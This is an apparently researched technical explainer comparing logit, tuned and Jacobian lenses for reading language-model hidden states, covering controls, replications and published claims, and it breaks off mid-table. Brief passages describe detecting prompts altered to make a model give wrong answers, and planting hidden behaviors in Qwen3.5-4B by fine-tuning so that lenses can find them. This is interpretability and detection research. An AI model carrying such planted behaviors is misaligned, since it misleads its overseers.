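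Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, developed a similar method at the same time, using linear regression to find the matrix A that minimizes the total squared distance between Ah and the final hidden state. Their map has no constant term, and its training doesn't involve the vocabulary. They fit it on only one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. In the 48-layer GPT-2, the top token decoded from early layers matched the model's final choice 28–45% of the time. Up to layer 44, the match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than when decoding the state unchanged.

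The two training objectives can lead to different readouts even with unlimited data. Suppose two equally common contexts have the same early state, but the model ends up with probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) in one and (0.5, 0.5) in the other. Minimizing KL divergence gives the average prediction, (0.7, 0.3). Regression gives the average final state. Ignoring normalization, this state decodes to (0.75, 0.25), because averaging logits is equivalent to taking a geometric mean of the probabilities. Regression takes much less compute, but it doesn't directly optimize the readout.

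### How well does it work?

Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and that its perplexity curves varied less between independently trained models. They plot these results but don't tabulate them. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for tuned lenses on the smallest GPT-2. The KL divergence from the model's output was highest in the early layers and 0.04 to 0.05 at the last, with an average of 0.54 over all 12 layers.

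Smooth improvement in a trained readout with depth is weak evidence that the model keeps a running prediction and refines it. An image classifier might detect edges first, then eyes, then whole faces. A trained readout would also improve at each of these steps, because faces are more useful than edges for naming the object.

The tuned lens was also much less biased than the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, meaning its average probability for each token was closer to the model's.

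Belrose and colleagues define the transfer penalty as the increase in prediction loss when a lens trained on one layer decodes another. The penalty was usually modest between nearby layers. In Pythia 12B, it grew as the layers' covariances became less similar. It was also larger when a lens was moved from a layer with outlier coordinates to a layer without them than in the reverse direction, which suggests that the lenses had come to depend on the outliers.

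Lenses can also transfer to fine-tuned models. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. The transferred lens increased the KL divergence by at most 0.3 bits per byte on general text and made no significant difference on assistant conversations. Belrose and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning hardly changes the representations that the lens uses. However, a lens that ignored the hidden state would have no transfer penalty between any two layers, and it would also transfer well to any fine-tuned model with similar average predictions. Good transfer is therefore evidence of stable representations only to the extent that the lens depends on the hidden state.

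Two applications in the tuned lens paper show that the readout does depend on the hidden states somewhere in the network. In the first, the researchers took prompts from nine multiple-choice tasks, added an instruction to print a wrong answer, and tried to detect the altered prompts from how the readout changed across layers. On BoolQ, one detector separated altered from normal prompts perfectly with the tuned lens but scored 0.61 with the logit lens, where 0.5 is chance. A constant readout couldn't have distinguished the prompts. But a simpler detector that measured how unusual the middle-layer hidden states were, without decoding them, also scored perfectly on BoolQ, and the tuned lens beat it on only one of the nine tasks.

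The second application measured how many layers Pythia 12B needs before its top answer stops changing. The model's answer also tended to settle later in training on questions that needed more layers. This correlation was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. On one of them, QQP, it was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

The training objective does not fully determine what the lens shows. Pettyjohn and colleagues compared a standard tuned lens with one that had the same number of parameters but a restricted form of A. The two were almost equally close to the model's output, with average KL divergences of 0.543 and 0.539, but they agreed on the top token 79% of the time. The restriction may not be the only reason, since repeated runs of one design might also disagree, but in either case a single word in a tuned-lens readout can depend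 on details of the lens's training.

### Causal basis extraction

A lens could match the model's output by relying on features that the model does not use. To test this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which finds the directions that most influence the lens's output. The method erases a direction v by replacing the state's component along v with its average over the dataset. The influence of v is the expected KL divergence between the lens's output before and after the erasure. The method first searches for the most influential direction, then repeatedly for the most influential direction perpendicular to those already found.

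The researchers then erased the same directions inside the running model, at every token position, and measured the change in its final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a strong effect on the lens but little effect on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits. That makes sense because attention can carry information from one token to another, while the lens decodes each token separately.

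The correlation is good evidence that the lens doesn't rely on irrelevant features at that layer, but some of it may reflect variance alone. Erasing a direction in which the states vary widely is likely to disturb both the model and almost any readout. Erasing other directions with the same variance would be a useful baseline.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether an intervention pushes the lens and the model toward the same words. They replaced the part of a state along the ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from another text. In Pythia 160M, the resulting changes in the lens's and the model's outputs were more alike in later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

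Neither test measures how much of the lens's accuracy comes from the hidden state h. The interventions change h but not the bias b, so they don't detect anything the lens gains from b.

### A readout that ignores its input

Let pₓ be the model's output in context x, let p̄ be its average over all contexts, and let q be a readout that is the same in every context. Because log(pₓ/q) = log(pₓ/p̄) + log(p̄/q), the expected KL divergence splits into two terms:

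E[KL(pₓ ‖ q)] = E[KL(pₓ ‖ p̄)] + KL(p̄ ‖ q)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The second is zero when q = p̄, so the best constant readout is the model's average output. If a lens can't get anything useful from the state, training will push it toward that average.

The second term is the bias that Belrose and colleagues measure, and it is zero for a readout that always gives the average output. Such a readout does better than the logit lens whenever the first term is smaller than the logit lens's expected KL divergence. For a lens that uses the state, the bias is a lower bound on the expected KL divergence, because averaging distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. The logit lens has a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo, so its expected divergence from the model's output is at least that large at those layers.

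An example with a three-token vocabulary shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two equally common contexts. The model gives "the" a probability of 0.6 in both, but it favors "cat" over "dog" by three to one in the first and "dog" over "cat" by the same ratio in the second. At an early layer, the logit lens gets the ratios between "cat" and "dog" right but lacks a constant of ln 6 (about 1.8) that later layers add to the logit of "the".

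| Readout (the, cat, dog) | First context | Second context | Expected KL, bits | Measured bias, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit lens | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Average output | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Logit lens plus trained constant | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The logit lens distinguishes the contexts perfectly and the average output doesn't distinguish them at all, yet the average output's expected divergence is about a seventh of the logit lens's. Even a constant readout of one-third for each token would score only 0.29 bits, the sum of the fixed 0.08 and a bias of 0.21. Comparing top tokens also favors the average output, which always ranks "the" first, as the model does, while the logit lens never does.

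Real models go through a similar stage. According to *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022), a model's output early in training closely matches overall word frequencies whatever the context, which is the best prediction possible without it. In the smallest GPT-2, the logit lens already includes part of such a constant, because the learned shift β in the final normalization favors frequent words. The trained constant therefore has less to add in that model than in one without such a shift.

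This also weakens one check of the tuned lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found mostly frequent words in early readouts and tested whether the lens itself was biased toward them. The average probability of frequent tokens in each layer's readout was comparable to that in the final output. A lens that ignored the state would match the final output's average exactly, yet still rank the most frequent token first every time.

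An appendix by Belrose and colleagues shows that the trained map can make even meaningless vectors look interpretable. They decoded vectors taken from the weights of a small Pythia model and scored how similar in meaning each vector's top tokens were. For one set of attention weights, the logit lens scored 0.116 on the real weights and 0.070 on randomly shuffled ones. The tuned lens scored 0.167 on the real weights and 0.116 on the shuffled ones, so it made the shuffled weights look about as meaningful as the real ones did under the logit lens. The constant b might explain this by pulling many different vectors toward the same group of words. The researchers included the shuffled weights for this reason, warning that the raw scores would greatly exaggerate the tuned lens's advantage.

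### The bias-only control

To separate the effects of A and b, one can train a lens with b alone:

BiasOnly(h) = LogitLens(h + b)

This is the first of the two steps Belrose and colleagues use to build the tuned lens, but they don't report separate results for it. Without those results, we can't rule out that a tuned lens beats the logit lens only by adding a constant. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, this seems to happen in the early layers of Anthropic's Claude.

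The bias-only lens adds a bias b to the hidden state h, but after the final normalization its output can be almost independent of h. If b is 100 times as long as h, the normalized sum points almost entirely along b. The model's average output is therefore a useful second control, and computing it requires only the model's predictions on a sample of text.

| Comparison, on text not used in training | What a lower expected KL divergence shows |
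|---|---|
| Bias-only lens against the average output | The state contains usable information in directions the unembedding matrix can already decode |
| Tuned lens against the bias-only lens | Multiplying by A makes more of the state's information usable |
| Tuned lens against the logit lens | Nothing specific, because the gain could come from b alone |

A full lens should have a lower KL divergence than a bias-only lens trained on the same data for the same layer. In the three-token example it can't, because the bias-only lens is already perfect. The tuned lens would still beat the logit lens by 0.55 bits, but that wouldn't be evidence that the model had changed how it encodes "cat" and "dog".

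Setting b to zero in a finished tuned lens isn't an adequate substitute for training the control, because A can also add a constant if all of a layer's states share a vector m. For example, A = I + c·mᵀ/|m|² maps any state m + u, with u perpendicular to m, to m + u + c, so it adds the same vector c to every state even when b is zero. Belrose and colleagues recognize that a probe can use such a direction as an implicit bias, so they erase directions by setting them to their average instead of zero. The regression of Yom Din and colleagues has no constant term, but it can add a constant in the same way. The shared vector is strong in the many models whose hidden states have average cosines close to 1.

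Shuffling the hidden states between texts doesn't give a suitable baseline either. If the perfect lens in the example received the state from the other context, its divergence would be 0.32 bits, because it would favor the wrong animal. A readout that ignores the state and always gives the average output has a divergence of only 0.08 bits. A lens can therefore beat the shuffled score and still do worse than that readout.

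Even a lens that beats both controls may use very little of the context. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a model's prediction as a combination of word frequencies and context, in which the weight on frequency depends on the input. A lens that recovered only this weight could beat every constant readout with no information about which rarer word comes next.

Yom Din and colleagues give an example of a readout that seems to use only one word. They masked the last word of a sentence, just after "had shoulder surgery in", and decoded BERT's state at that position. At layer 4, the top tokens were "time", "it", "her", "them" and "work", which can all follow "in" but have nothing to do with surgery. By layer 12 the top tokens were years such as 2009, and the final output favored months. Human judges accepted 85% of the regression's top-five tokens as grammatical, compared with 53%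 when decoding the state unchanged, but words like "it" and "them" can pass that test in many sentences.

### Computing ahead of the model

A trained map can also perform a computation that the model hasn't performed yet. In the model with four capitals, the early states could encode countries instead of answers, with (0, 1) for France, (−1, 0) for Italy, and so on. The later layer would then look up the capital instead of rotating an answer that is already there. The vectors and the matrix A would be the same as before, so the lens would still read out Paris, even though the model had so far only identified France.

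Training on the model's own output doesn't prevent this, because that output is the result of every layer. A map trained at layer 3 improves its score by reproducing any part of the later computation that a single matrix can approximate. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) states that a lens trained on the model's output cannot learn information beyond what the model has already computed, which is true of the model as a whole but not of the layer being decoded. The documentation of *Tuned Lens*, the official software package from FAR and EleutherAI, accordingly describes the readout as "the best prediction that can be made" from the intermediate state, which is a prediction the model need not have made.

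A lens trained on the input embedding, before any layer has run, can only learn to predict from the current token, for example that "York" often follows "New". Its score is a useful third baseline for the deeper layers. If the lens at a deeper layer scores no better, the score gives no evidence that the layer added anything to the prediction, even if its readout looks sensible.

*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) reports what appears to be a real case, using probes trained on correct answers to decode the digits of a result from small arithmetic models at the equals sign. Some digits seemed to be present in earlier layers but not in layer 3, the last one tested. The paper attributes this to the probes partly solving the problem themselves, because a result the model had computed should still have been present in layer 3. A tuned lens is harder to check this way because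 its target is the final output. Its match with that output normally improves toward the last layer, whether or not the maps for earlier layers did some of the later computation themselves.

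## How do the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses compare on known intermediate concepts?

Suppose a prompt asks for the color of a planet that it describes but doesn't name. The model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red", so a lens that shows what the middle layers are computing should show "Mars". A tuned lens may show "red" instead, because it is trained to predict the model's final output from every layer. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a layer's activations affect the model's output, rather than being trained to predict that output.

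### The Jacobian lens

A small change to a hidden state changes the final hidden state at the same token and, through attention, at later tokens. For very small changes this effect is linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. The entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final state per unit of change in coordinate j of the hidden state. The Jacobian differs from text to text, so Gurnee and colleagues average it for each layer:

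J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t) over prompts, tokens t, and tokens t′ at or after t

JacobianLens(h) = LogitLens(Jh)

The average is meant to capture what a hidden state generally makes the model likely to output, now or later, and to leave out how a particular text uses that state. The corpus is 1,000 128-token prompts from text similar to the pretraining data. Each prompt takes one forward pass and one backward pass per coordinate of the hidden state. The lens has no training objective or constant term, and setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in their tests, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier.

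*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that Anthropic's released code differs slightly from this formula. The code sums the effects on later tokens instead of averaging them, and it skips the first 16 tokens of each prompt, which act as attention sinks. If every pair of tokens has equal weight, summing only multiplies J by a constant, which the final normalization removes. Skipping the first tokens can matter much more because their hidden states are unusual.

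### Why a derivative differs from a regression

Let x be 1 in the half of the texts where a hidden state encodes Mars and 0 in the other half. The later layers add x to the score for "Mars". They also look up the planet's color, adding 2 to the score for "red" whenever x is above 0.5.

At both x = 0 and x = 1, the derivative with respect to x is 1 for the "Mars" score and 0 for the "red" score. The Jacobian lens averages these derivatives, so it shows "Mars". A regression compares the texts where x is 0 with those where x is 1 and finds slopes of 1 for "Mars" and 2 for "red". It therefore shows "red", because its slopes include the effect of the lookup that the later layers perform.

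Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives essentially this explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which he wrote at Anthropic's invitation. He says an infinitesimal change is too small to set off the further processing that a regression would pick up. Nanda treats the tuned lens as a regression. It actually minimizes KL divergence, but like a regression, it learns any association that improves the match with the output.

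A regression can also pick up associations between tokens. If a model usually encodes "rust" at a second token when it encodes Mars at the first, and only "rust" raises the score for "red", a regression on the first token's state will still link Mars to "red". The derivative won't make this link because it holds the second token fixed.

The contrast between the two lenses depends on how the hidden states are distributed. Suppose x followed a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as before (both 0.5), and the jump at 0.5 were slightly smoothed. The density of x at the threshold would be about 0.8, so the average derivative for "red" would be 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The regression slope would also be 1.6, and both lenses would show "red". In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) use Stein's lemma to show that the average Jacobian equals the regression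 matrix whenever hidden states are normally distributed. In Qwen3-8B, they found that the errors from non-normal states and from nonlinearity were largest in early layers and shrank toward the output.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real hidden states are far from normally distributed, partly because of massive activations. Their objection supports treating the two lenses as different tools, but it also means that J is not guaranteed to be the best linear summary of the later layers.

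Averaging also favors some directions over others. Ostrow and colleagues show that the strength of a direction in J is the product of three factors: the average size of its effect, how steady the effect is across later tokens, and how consistent it is across contexts. If a direction raises the score for "bank" in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, and the lens misses it however much the model depends on it.

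Variance isn't one of the three factors, so a direction can be strong in J and still account for almost none of the variance in the hidden states. Consistent with this, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) mention in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the part of the hidden states that a few of the lens's word vectors can describe makes up less than 10% of the variance in every layer.

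Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens depends partly on how the network treats hidden states that no real text produces, because a small step in an arbitrary direction usually leads to such a state and J includes the network's response to it. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) used this to change the readout of a Llama model without noticeably changing its behavior. For a sentence about fruit flies and a banana, a small added adapter lowered "banana" to rank 83 and raised the unrelated word "toaster" to rank 1. The model's predictions changed by a KL divergence of only about 0.0006.

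### Finding the unspoken concept

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts: multi-step facts, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry, and typos. In each prompt, the model has to compute a known concept that is neither in the text nor the predicted output. A lens recovers the concept at k if, at a token chosen in advance, the concept is among the lens's top k words in at least one layer. The score combines the recovery rates for many values of k, and a lens that always ranked the concept first would get 1.

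The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens did worse than both and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets the next token is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token doesn't reveal the intermediate concept.

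One of their examples works like the question about the planet. The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens finds "Mars" and "red" in the same upper layers but produces fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onward. "Mars" does appear lower in its ranking in some layers, so the output word crowds the concept out without always erasing it. (The layer numbers seem to be percentages of the model's depth, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the range in which the Jacobian lens is informative as about 38–92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5.)

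Counting a success in any layer may favor lenses whose top words keep changing. A lens that shows fifty different words across fifty layers has fifty chances to name the concept, whereas one that repeats the same word has in effect only one. Scoring each readout against the concept from a different prompt in the same set would show how large this effect is. The rule also doesn't distinguish between successes in early and late layers. Nanda points out that the concepts are probably still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well, so the scores may understate the Jacobian lens's advantage in earlier layers.

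The test covers only concepts that have their own token. For some other concepts, the lens shows only part of the word, such as "black" when Claude considers blackmail or "phot" for photosynthesis.

### Does the model use the directions?

Each lens assigns every word a direction in the hidden state that raises the word's score. Gurnee and colleagues removed the hidden state's component along the unspoken concept's direction and measured the KL divergence between the outputs before and after. On multi-step facts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction had about twice the effect of removing the direction from either of the other two lenses.

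Some of that advantage follows from how the Jacobian lens is defined. Its direction for a word is the one along which a small change raises the word's score most on average, so removing it should disturb the output more than removing a direction chosen another way. Removing the direction of an unrelated word would be a useful baseline.

The swap test is stronger evidence because it requires a particular answer. If the prompt asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne, exchanging the components for "France" and "Italy" should change the answer from Paris to Rome. Across models of three sizes, these swaps succeeded substantially more often with the Jacobian lens than with the logit or tuned lens.

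Nanda thinks it unlikely that "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for Frenchness in Claude, because in the relevant layers swapping the intermediate concept worked better than swapping the answer. If they did share one, swapping the countries would also swap the capitals.

The ranking reverses when the test is agreement with the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens is then the best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens has a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues call this a feature, because they didn't design the lens to predict the output. That is reasonable, but it means the tuned and Jacobian lenses each win the test closest to their own definition. Next-token agreement also penalizes any lens without a suitable constant, even one that distinguishes contexts perfectly.

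### No two lenses agree in the early layers

Gurnee and colleagues also measured, at every layer, the cosine similarity between two lenses' directions for the same word, averaged over the vocabulary, and how often the two lenses gave the same top word on ordinary text.

| Layers | Directions | Readouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Logit and tuned lens have a cosine of about 0.9, and the Jacobian lens is nearly perpendicular to both | Almost no agreement between any two lenses |
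| About 38–58 | The cosine between Jacobian and logit lens rises from near 0 to about 0.7 | Still little agreement, but the Jacobian lens starts to recover concepts |
| About 62–92 | Increasingly similar | Jacobian and logit lens converge, while the tuned lens differs from both |
| Last few layers | Cosines approach 1 | All three agree on the next token |

In the first third of the network, the logit and tuned lenses have nearly the same directions by cosine similarity, but their top words almost never match. The top words can differ because the cosine compares only the lenses' matrices and omits the tuned lens's constant vector b. Removing b reduced the KL divergence between the two readouts to almost zero. The trained matrix was therefore practically the identity, and the tuned lens's entire advantage over the logit lens in these layers came from adding the same vector to every hidden state.

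In the first third of this model, the tuned lens improved on the logit lens without using any information about the text, which a bias-only control would reveal. This undermines the common practice of treating a tuned-lens readout that gets closer to the model's output from the first layer onward as evidence of a prediction taking shape.

Gurnee and colleagues say that the tuned lens ignores its input there, which slightly overstates the case. The improvement over the logit lens doesn't depend on the input, but the full readout, LogitLens(h + b), still depends on h unless b is much longer than h.

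A better matrix may have been possible. The standard recipe starts the matrix at the identity, trains it briefly and applies weight decay, all of which tend to keep it near the identity. Hidden states with small norms would slow its learning further. In plain gradient descent with step size η, one step on a state h changes the constant b by −ηg and the matrix A by −ηghᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to Ah + b. For the same state, the change in A moves Ah by −ηg|h|². If |h|² is 0.1, b corrects the readout ten times as fast as A does.

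If Anthropic followed that recipe, its result could partly reflect unfinished training. Yom Din and colleagues' regression maps don't depend on a starting point, and they did much better than the logit lens in GPT-2's early layers. But these maps can also add a constant, so they don't settle the question. Training the tuned lens for longer and without weight decay, then comparing it with a bias-only lens, would settle it.

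Gurnee and colleagues describe the Jacobian lens's readouts as noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, so it does not solve the problem in these layers. Its word directions there all lie in a low-dimensional subspace, which explains why they are nearly perpendicular to the other lenses' word directions. A sensible word from any of the three lenses at this depth needs support from another method.

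### How much comes from future tokens?

Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens corrects for changes in encoding between layers and includes effects on later tokens. Nanda illustrates the second difference with the name Michael Jordan. After reading "Jordan", the model retrieves facts about him, including basketball. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but may well come up later, so a lens that includes later tokens should detect it more easily.

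Anthropic also tested a version of the Jacobian lens limited to the effect on the same token. Nanda notes that such versions beat the logit lens only mildly and attributes the rest of the full lens's advantage to its inclusion of effects on future tokens. But Nanda also reports the researchers' impression that even the limited version reads earlier layers better than the logit lens does, and thinks their scores don't capture this advantage well.

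Results from Qwen3-8B suggest the opposite. On the same six kinds of tasks, Yan and colleagues counted the layer-token pairs in which the unspoken concept was among the top ten words.

| Effects included in the average | Average count |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Same token only | 17.1 |
| Later tokens only | 15.0 |
| The strongest 20% of token pairs | 22.1 |

Leaving out all future tokens reduced the count by only about 9%. Yan and colleagues didn't include the logit lens, so we can't tell how much of its gap to the Jacobian lens would remain on this measure. The higher count for the strongest pairs suggests that most pairs mainly add noise.

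None of these tests separates the effect of using a derivative from the effect of the choice of target. Training a tuned lens to also match the model's outputs at later tokens would separate them. If that lens still skipped "Mars" and showed "red", the derivative would be responsible for the difference.

### Replications on other models

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B. They averaged over 25 prompts, which should be enough, since Anthropic's lens beat both alternatives with as few as 10. They had to write new prompt sets suited to a weaker model.

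| Prompt set | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual | Replicated, both for reading the concept and for swapping it |
| Typos | Replicated |
| Associations | Poor scores, but Nanda counts it as a success |
| Multi-step facts | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the concept |
| Poetry, arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda defends the verdict on associations by noting that the test accepted only one word as correct, and that related words ranked much higher than others. For multi-step facts, Nanda suspects that the prompts were too easy and included closely related pairs like France and Paris. The failures on poetry and arithmetic may come from errors in the replication or from the weaker model. These explanations are plausible, but only two of the six sets clearly replicated. Nanda's confidence in the paper is based more on its evidence that models store intermediate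 results in a readable form than on this comparison of lenses.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tested the Jacobian lens on a different task. The researchers planted hidden behaviors in Qwen3.5-4B, extracted the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights, and checked how highly each lens ranked a word naming the behavior. The Jacobian lens gave a better median rank across layers than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. When they combined the layers into one ranking, the Jacobian lens rarely did better than the logit lens, because it ranked the same unrelated words highly in many layers. A word's appearance in its readouts at many layers is therefore weak evidence that the word is meaningful.

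The forum post that traced much of the smallest GPT-2's readability to word frequency mainly tried to replicate the Jacobian lens, and failed. In that model, the logit lens ranked the model's next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens did better at one of 23 layers, with median ranks of 221 and 220.

This result is weak evidence about unspoken concepts. The test measured next-token agreement, on which Anthropic also ranks the Jacobian lens last, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2 models. Models this small may also compute few intermediate concepts of the kind Anthropic looked for. The small number of texts used to compute J is a less convincing explanation, because going from 30 to 150 hardly changed the result. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting words up to five tokens ahead, and that result is harder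 to dismiss because the task is closer to the lens's purpose.

In early layers, the Jacobian lens's typical rank improved from 8,320 with no tokens skipped to 1,937 when the first 16 were skipped and 408 when the first 32 were. Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from excluding the first several tokens in Claude. Evidently, a few extreme hidden states can dominate the average Jacobian in one model but hardly affect it in another.

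A lens that always shows common tokens can get a good median rank because those tokens are often correct. In the post's GPT-2 test, the Jacobian lens won at 7 of 11 layers when it kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J. But across 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all of them fillers such as commas and spaces. The entries it kept came from two of GPT-2's known rogue dimensions. Counting how many different top tokens a lens produces is an easy way to catch this problem.

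### Tuned lenses on image tokens

Some models convert each image patch into a vector that a language model processes like a token. *LatentLens* trained tuned lenses on these vectors for four combinations of language model and image encoder. GPT-5 judged whether any of a readout's top five words fit the image patch. The last column gives results for the paper's own method, which compares each vector with the hidden states of words in a large collection of captions.

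| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B and DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2 7B and SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo 7B and CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

The tuned lens gained 1.8 percentage points on one combination and lost on the other three. With OLMo, it helped in early layers, but the share of interpretable readouts fell by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31. Initializing the lens at the identity and using weight decay didn't prevent this drop.

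A likely reason is that the tuned lens is trained to match the model's output. Training scored these models only on the words of the caption, so their output at an image patch need not mean anything useful, and a lens can match it closely without describing the patch. The lenses were also trained on only about 1.15 million image tokens, compared with 65.5 million text tokens in the standard recipe, so more training might have helped.

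The much higher scores in the last column show that the image vectors contained recognizable information that the output matrix couldn't decode. But LatentLens relies on cosine similarity, so it can have the same problem discussed earlier. In three other models, a few caption vectors were the nearest neighbors of most image patches, whatever the image showed. A November 2026 update standardized every coordinate, separately for image and caption vectors. This removed the false neighbors, and the share of interpretable patches then stayed at roughly 50–80% in all layers.

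## Which claims drawn from vocabulary readouts survive better controls?

Researchers have used lenses to claim that language models predict common words in their first layers, pass through English before producing other languages, reach correct answers and then replace them, and arrive at a final answer at a particular depth. Some of these results could come from a constant in the lens, an output vector with a large norm, or a trained map that does computation the model only does in later layers, so each claim needs a test that rules out these causes.

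Nobody seems to have systematically audited published lens claims, and four cases are too few to estimate how many would hold up. But these four concern models with public weights, so anyone can retest the claims. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that outsiders can't fully repeat several other interpretability results, including Anthropic's interventions with the Jacobian lens, because they can't access the models.

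### Do early layers guess common words?

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* gave four models the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and decoded every layer with a tuned lens. In Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common tokens in more than 75% of the first layer's readouts, but in only about 33% of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of these early top tokens no longer ranked first by the last layer. The paper interprets the common tokens as guesses that later layers refine.

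A readout can show this pattern even if the model makes no such guess. For example, a model might see five equally common contexts and, in each one, give "the" a probability of 0.2 and give 0.8 to a noun that fits only that context. A readout that ignores the hidden state and always shows the model's average output would give 0.2 to "the" and 0.16 to each of the five nouns. "The" would rank first in all five readouts but in none of the model's predictions, even though its average probability is 0.2 in both.

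The same is true of real text. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of Wikipedia. A readout that always predicted Wikipedia's token frequencies would be well calibrated, giving these ten tokens a combined probability of about 25%, but it would always rank one of them first. The paper's comparison of average probabilities is therefore inconclusive.

The ten tokens accounted for 75% of the lens's top tokens, compared with 33% for the model itself and 100% for a readout that ignores its input. The remaining quarter shows that the lens used the state to some extent, but a map that used only the current token would also produce some variety.

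The researchers also retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the training loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a token ranked between 101st and 1,000th. "The" remained the second most frequent top token in the early layers. This makes it unlikely that "the" ranked first so often only because it made up so much of the training loss.

It's less clear what kept "the" near the top. If the loss multiplies each token's term by a weight w, the best readout gives each token a probability proportional to w times the model's probability. A fully trained lens should therefore have made "the" about 1,000 times less likely relative to other tokens, even if the state encoded it clearly. The hidden state may have counteracted this, but so may the other nine common tokens, which kept their full weight. If their output vectors share a direction with the vector for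 "the", a constant that raises them also raises "the". A bias-only lens trained with the same altered loss would help separate these explanations. The distinction matters because in the early layers of Claude, the tuned lens's entire advantage over the logit lens came from its constant.

The paper also argues that, because the same objective trains every layer's map, a biased objective would favor common tokens at every layer, whereas common tokens dominate only the early layers. But a trained map defaults to average token frequencies only where it can't decode the state. Later states are easier to decode, so this kind of artifact would also fade with depth.

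The logit lens mostly shows less common tokens in early layers. Common words appear there only after a trained map has changed the hidden state, so early layers don't promote them in the directions the output matrix uses to compute logits.

The paper's causal experiment provides good evidence for a different claim, that the answer position acquires the set of possible answers partway through the network. The experiment uses activation patching, in which researchers copy a hidden state from one run of a model into another and see how the output changes. They took the state at the answer position of a sentiment question, which the model answers with "positive" or "negative", and copied it into the run for a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. The model still output a letter when they patched an early layer, but it output "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one.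 This experiment doesn't test whether early layers guess common words.

The result that survives better controls is that a trained linear map can decode little from the first layers beyond common words and what can be predicted from the current token. Whether the model itself makes frequency-based guesses remains untested.

The same problem affects a related finding. Determiners such as "the" first reached the top of the readout around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. The paper interprets this as a sign that easier words need less computation. But a readout that always shows "the" matches the model's final prediction from the first layer whenever that prediction is "the". Determiners would therefore seem to finish early even if the model processed every word to the same depth.

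### Do models pass through English?

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) studied the Llama 2 models, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives a fifth French word, "fleur", for the model to translate. The correct answer is 花, and the English word "flower" doesn't appear in the prompt. The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read the probabilities of both words from the logit lens.

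Neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the network. The English word then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it near the end. In the 80-layer Llama 2 70B, the researchers distinguished three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Token energy | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
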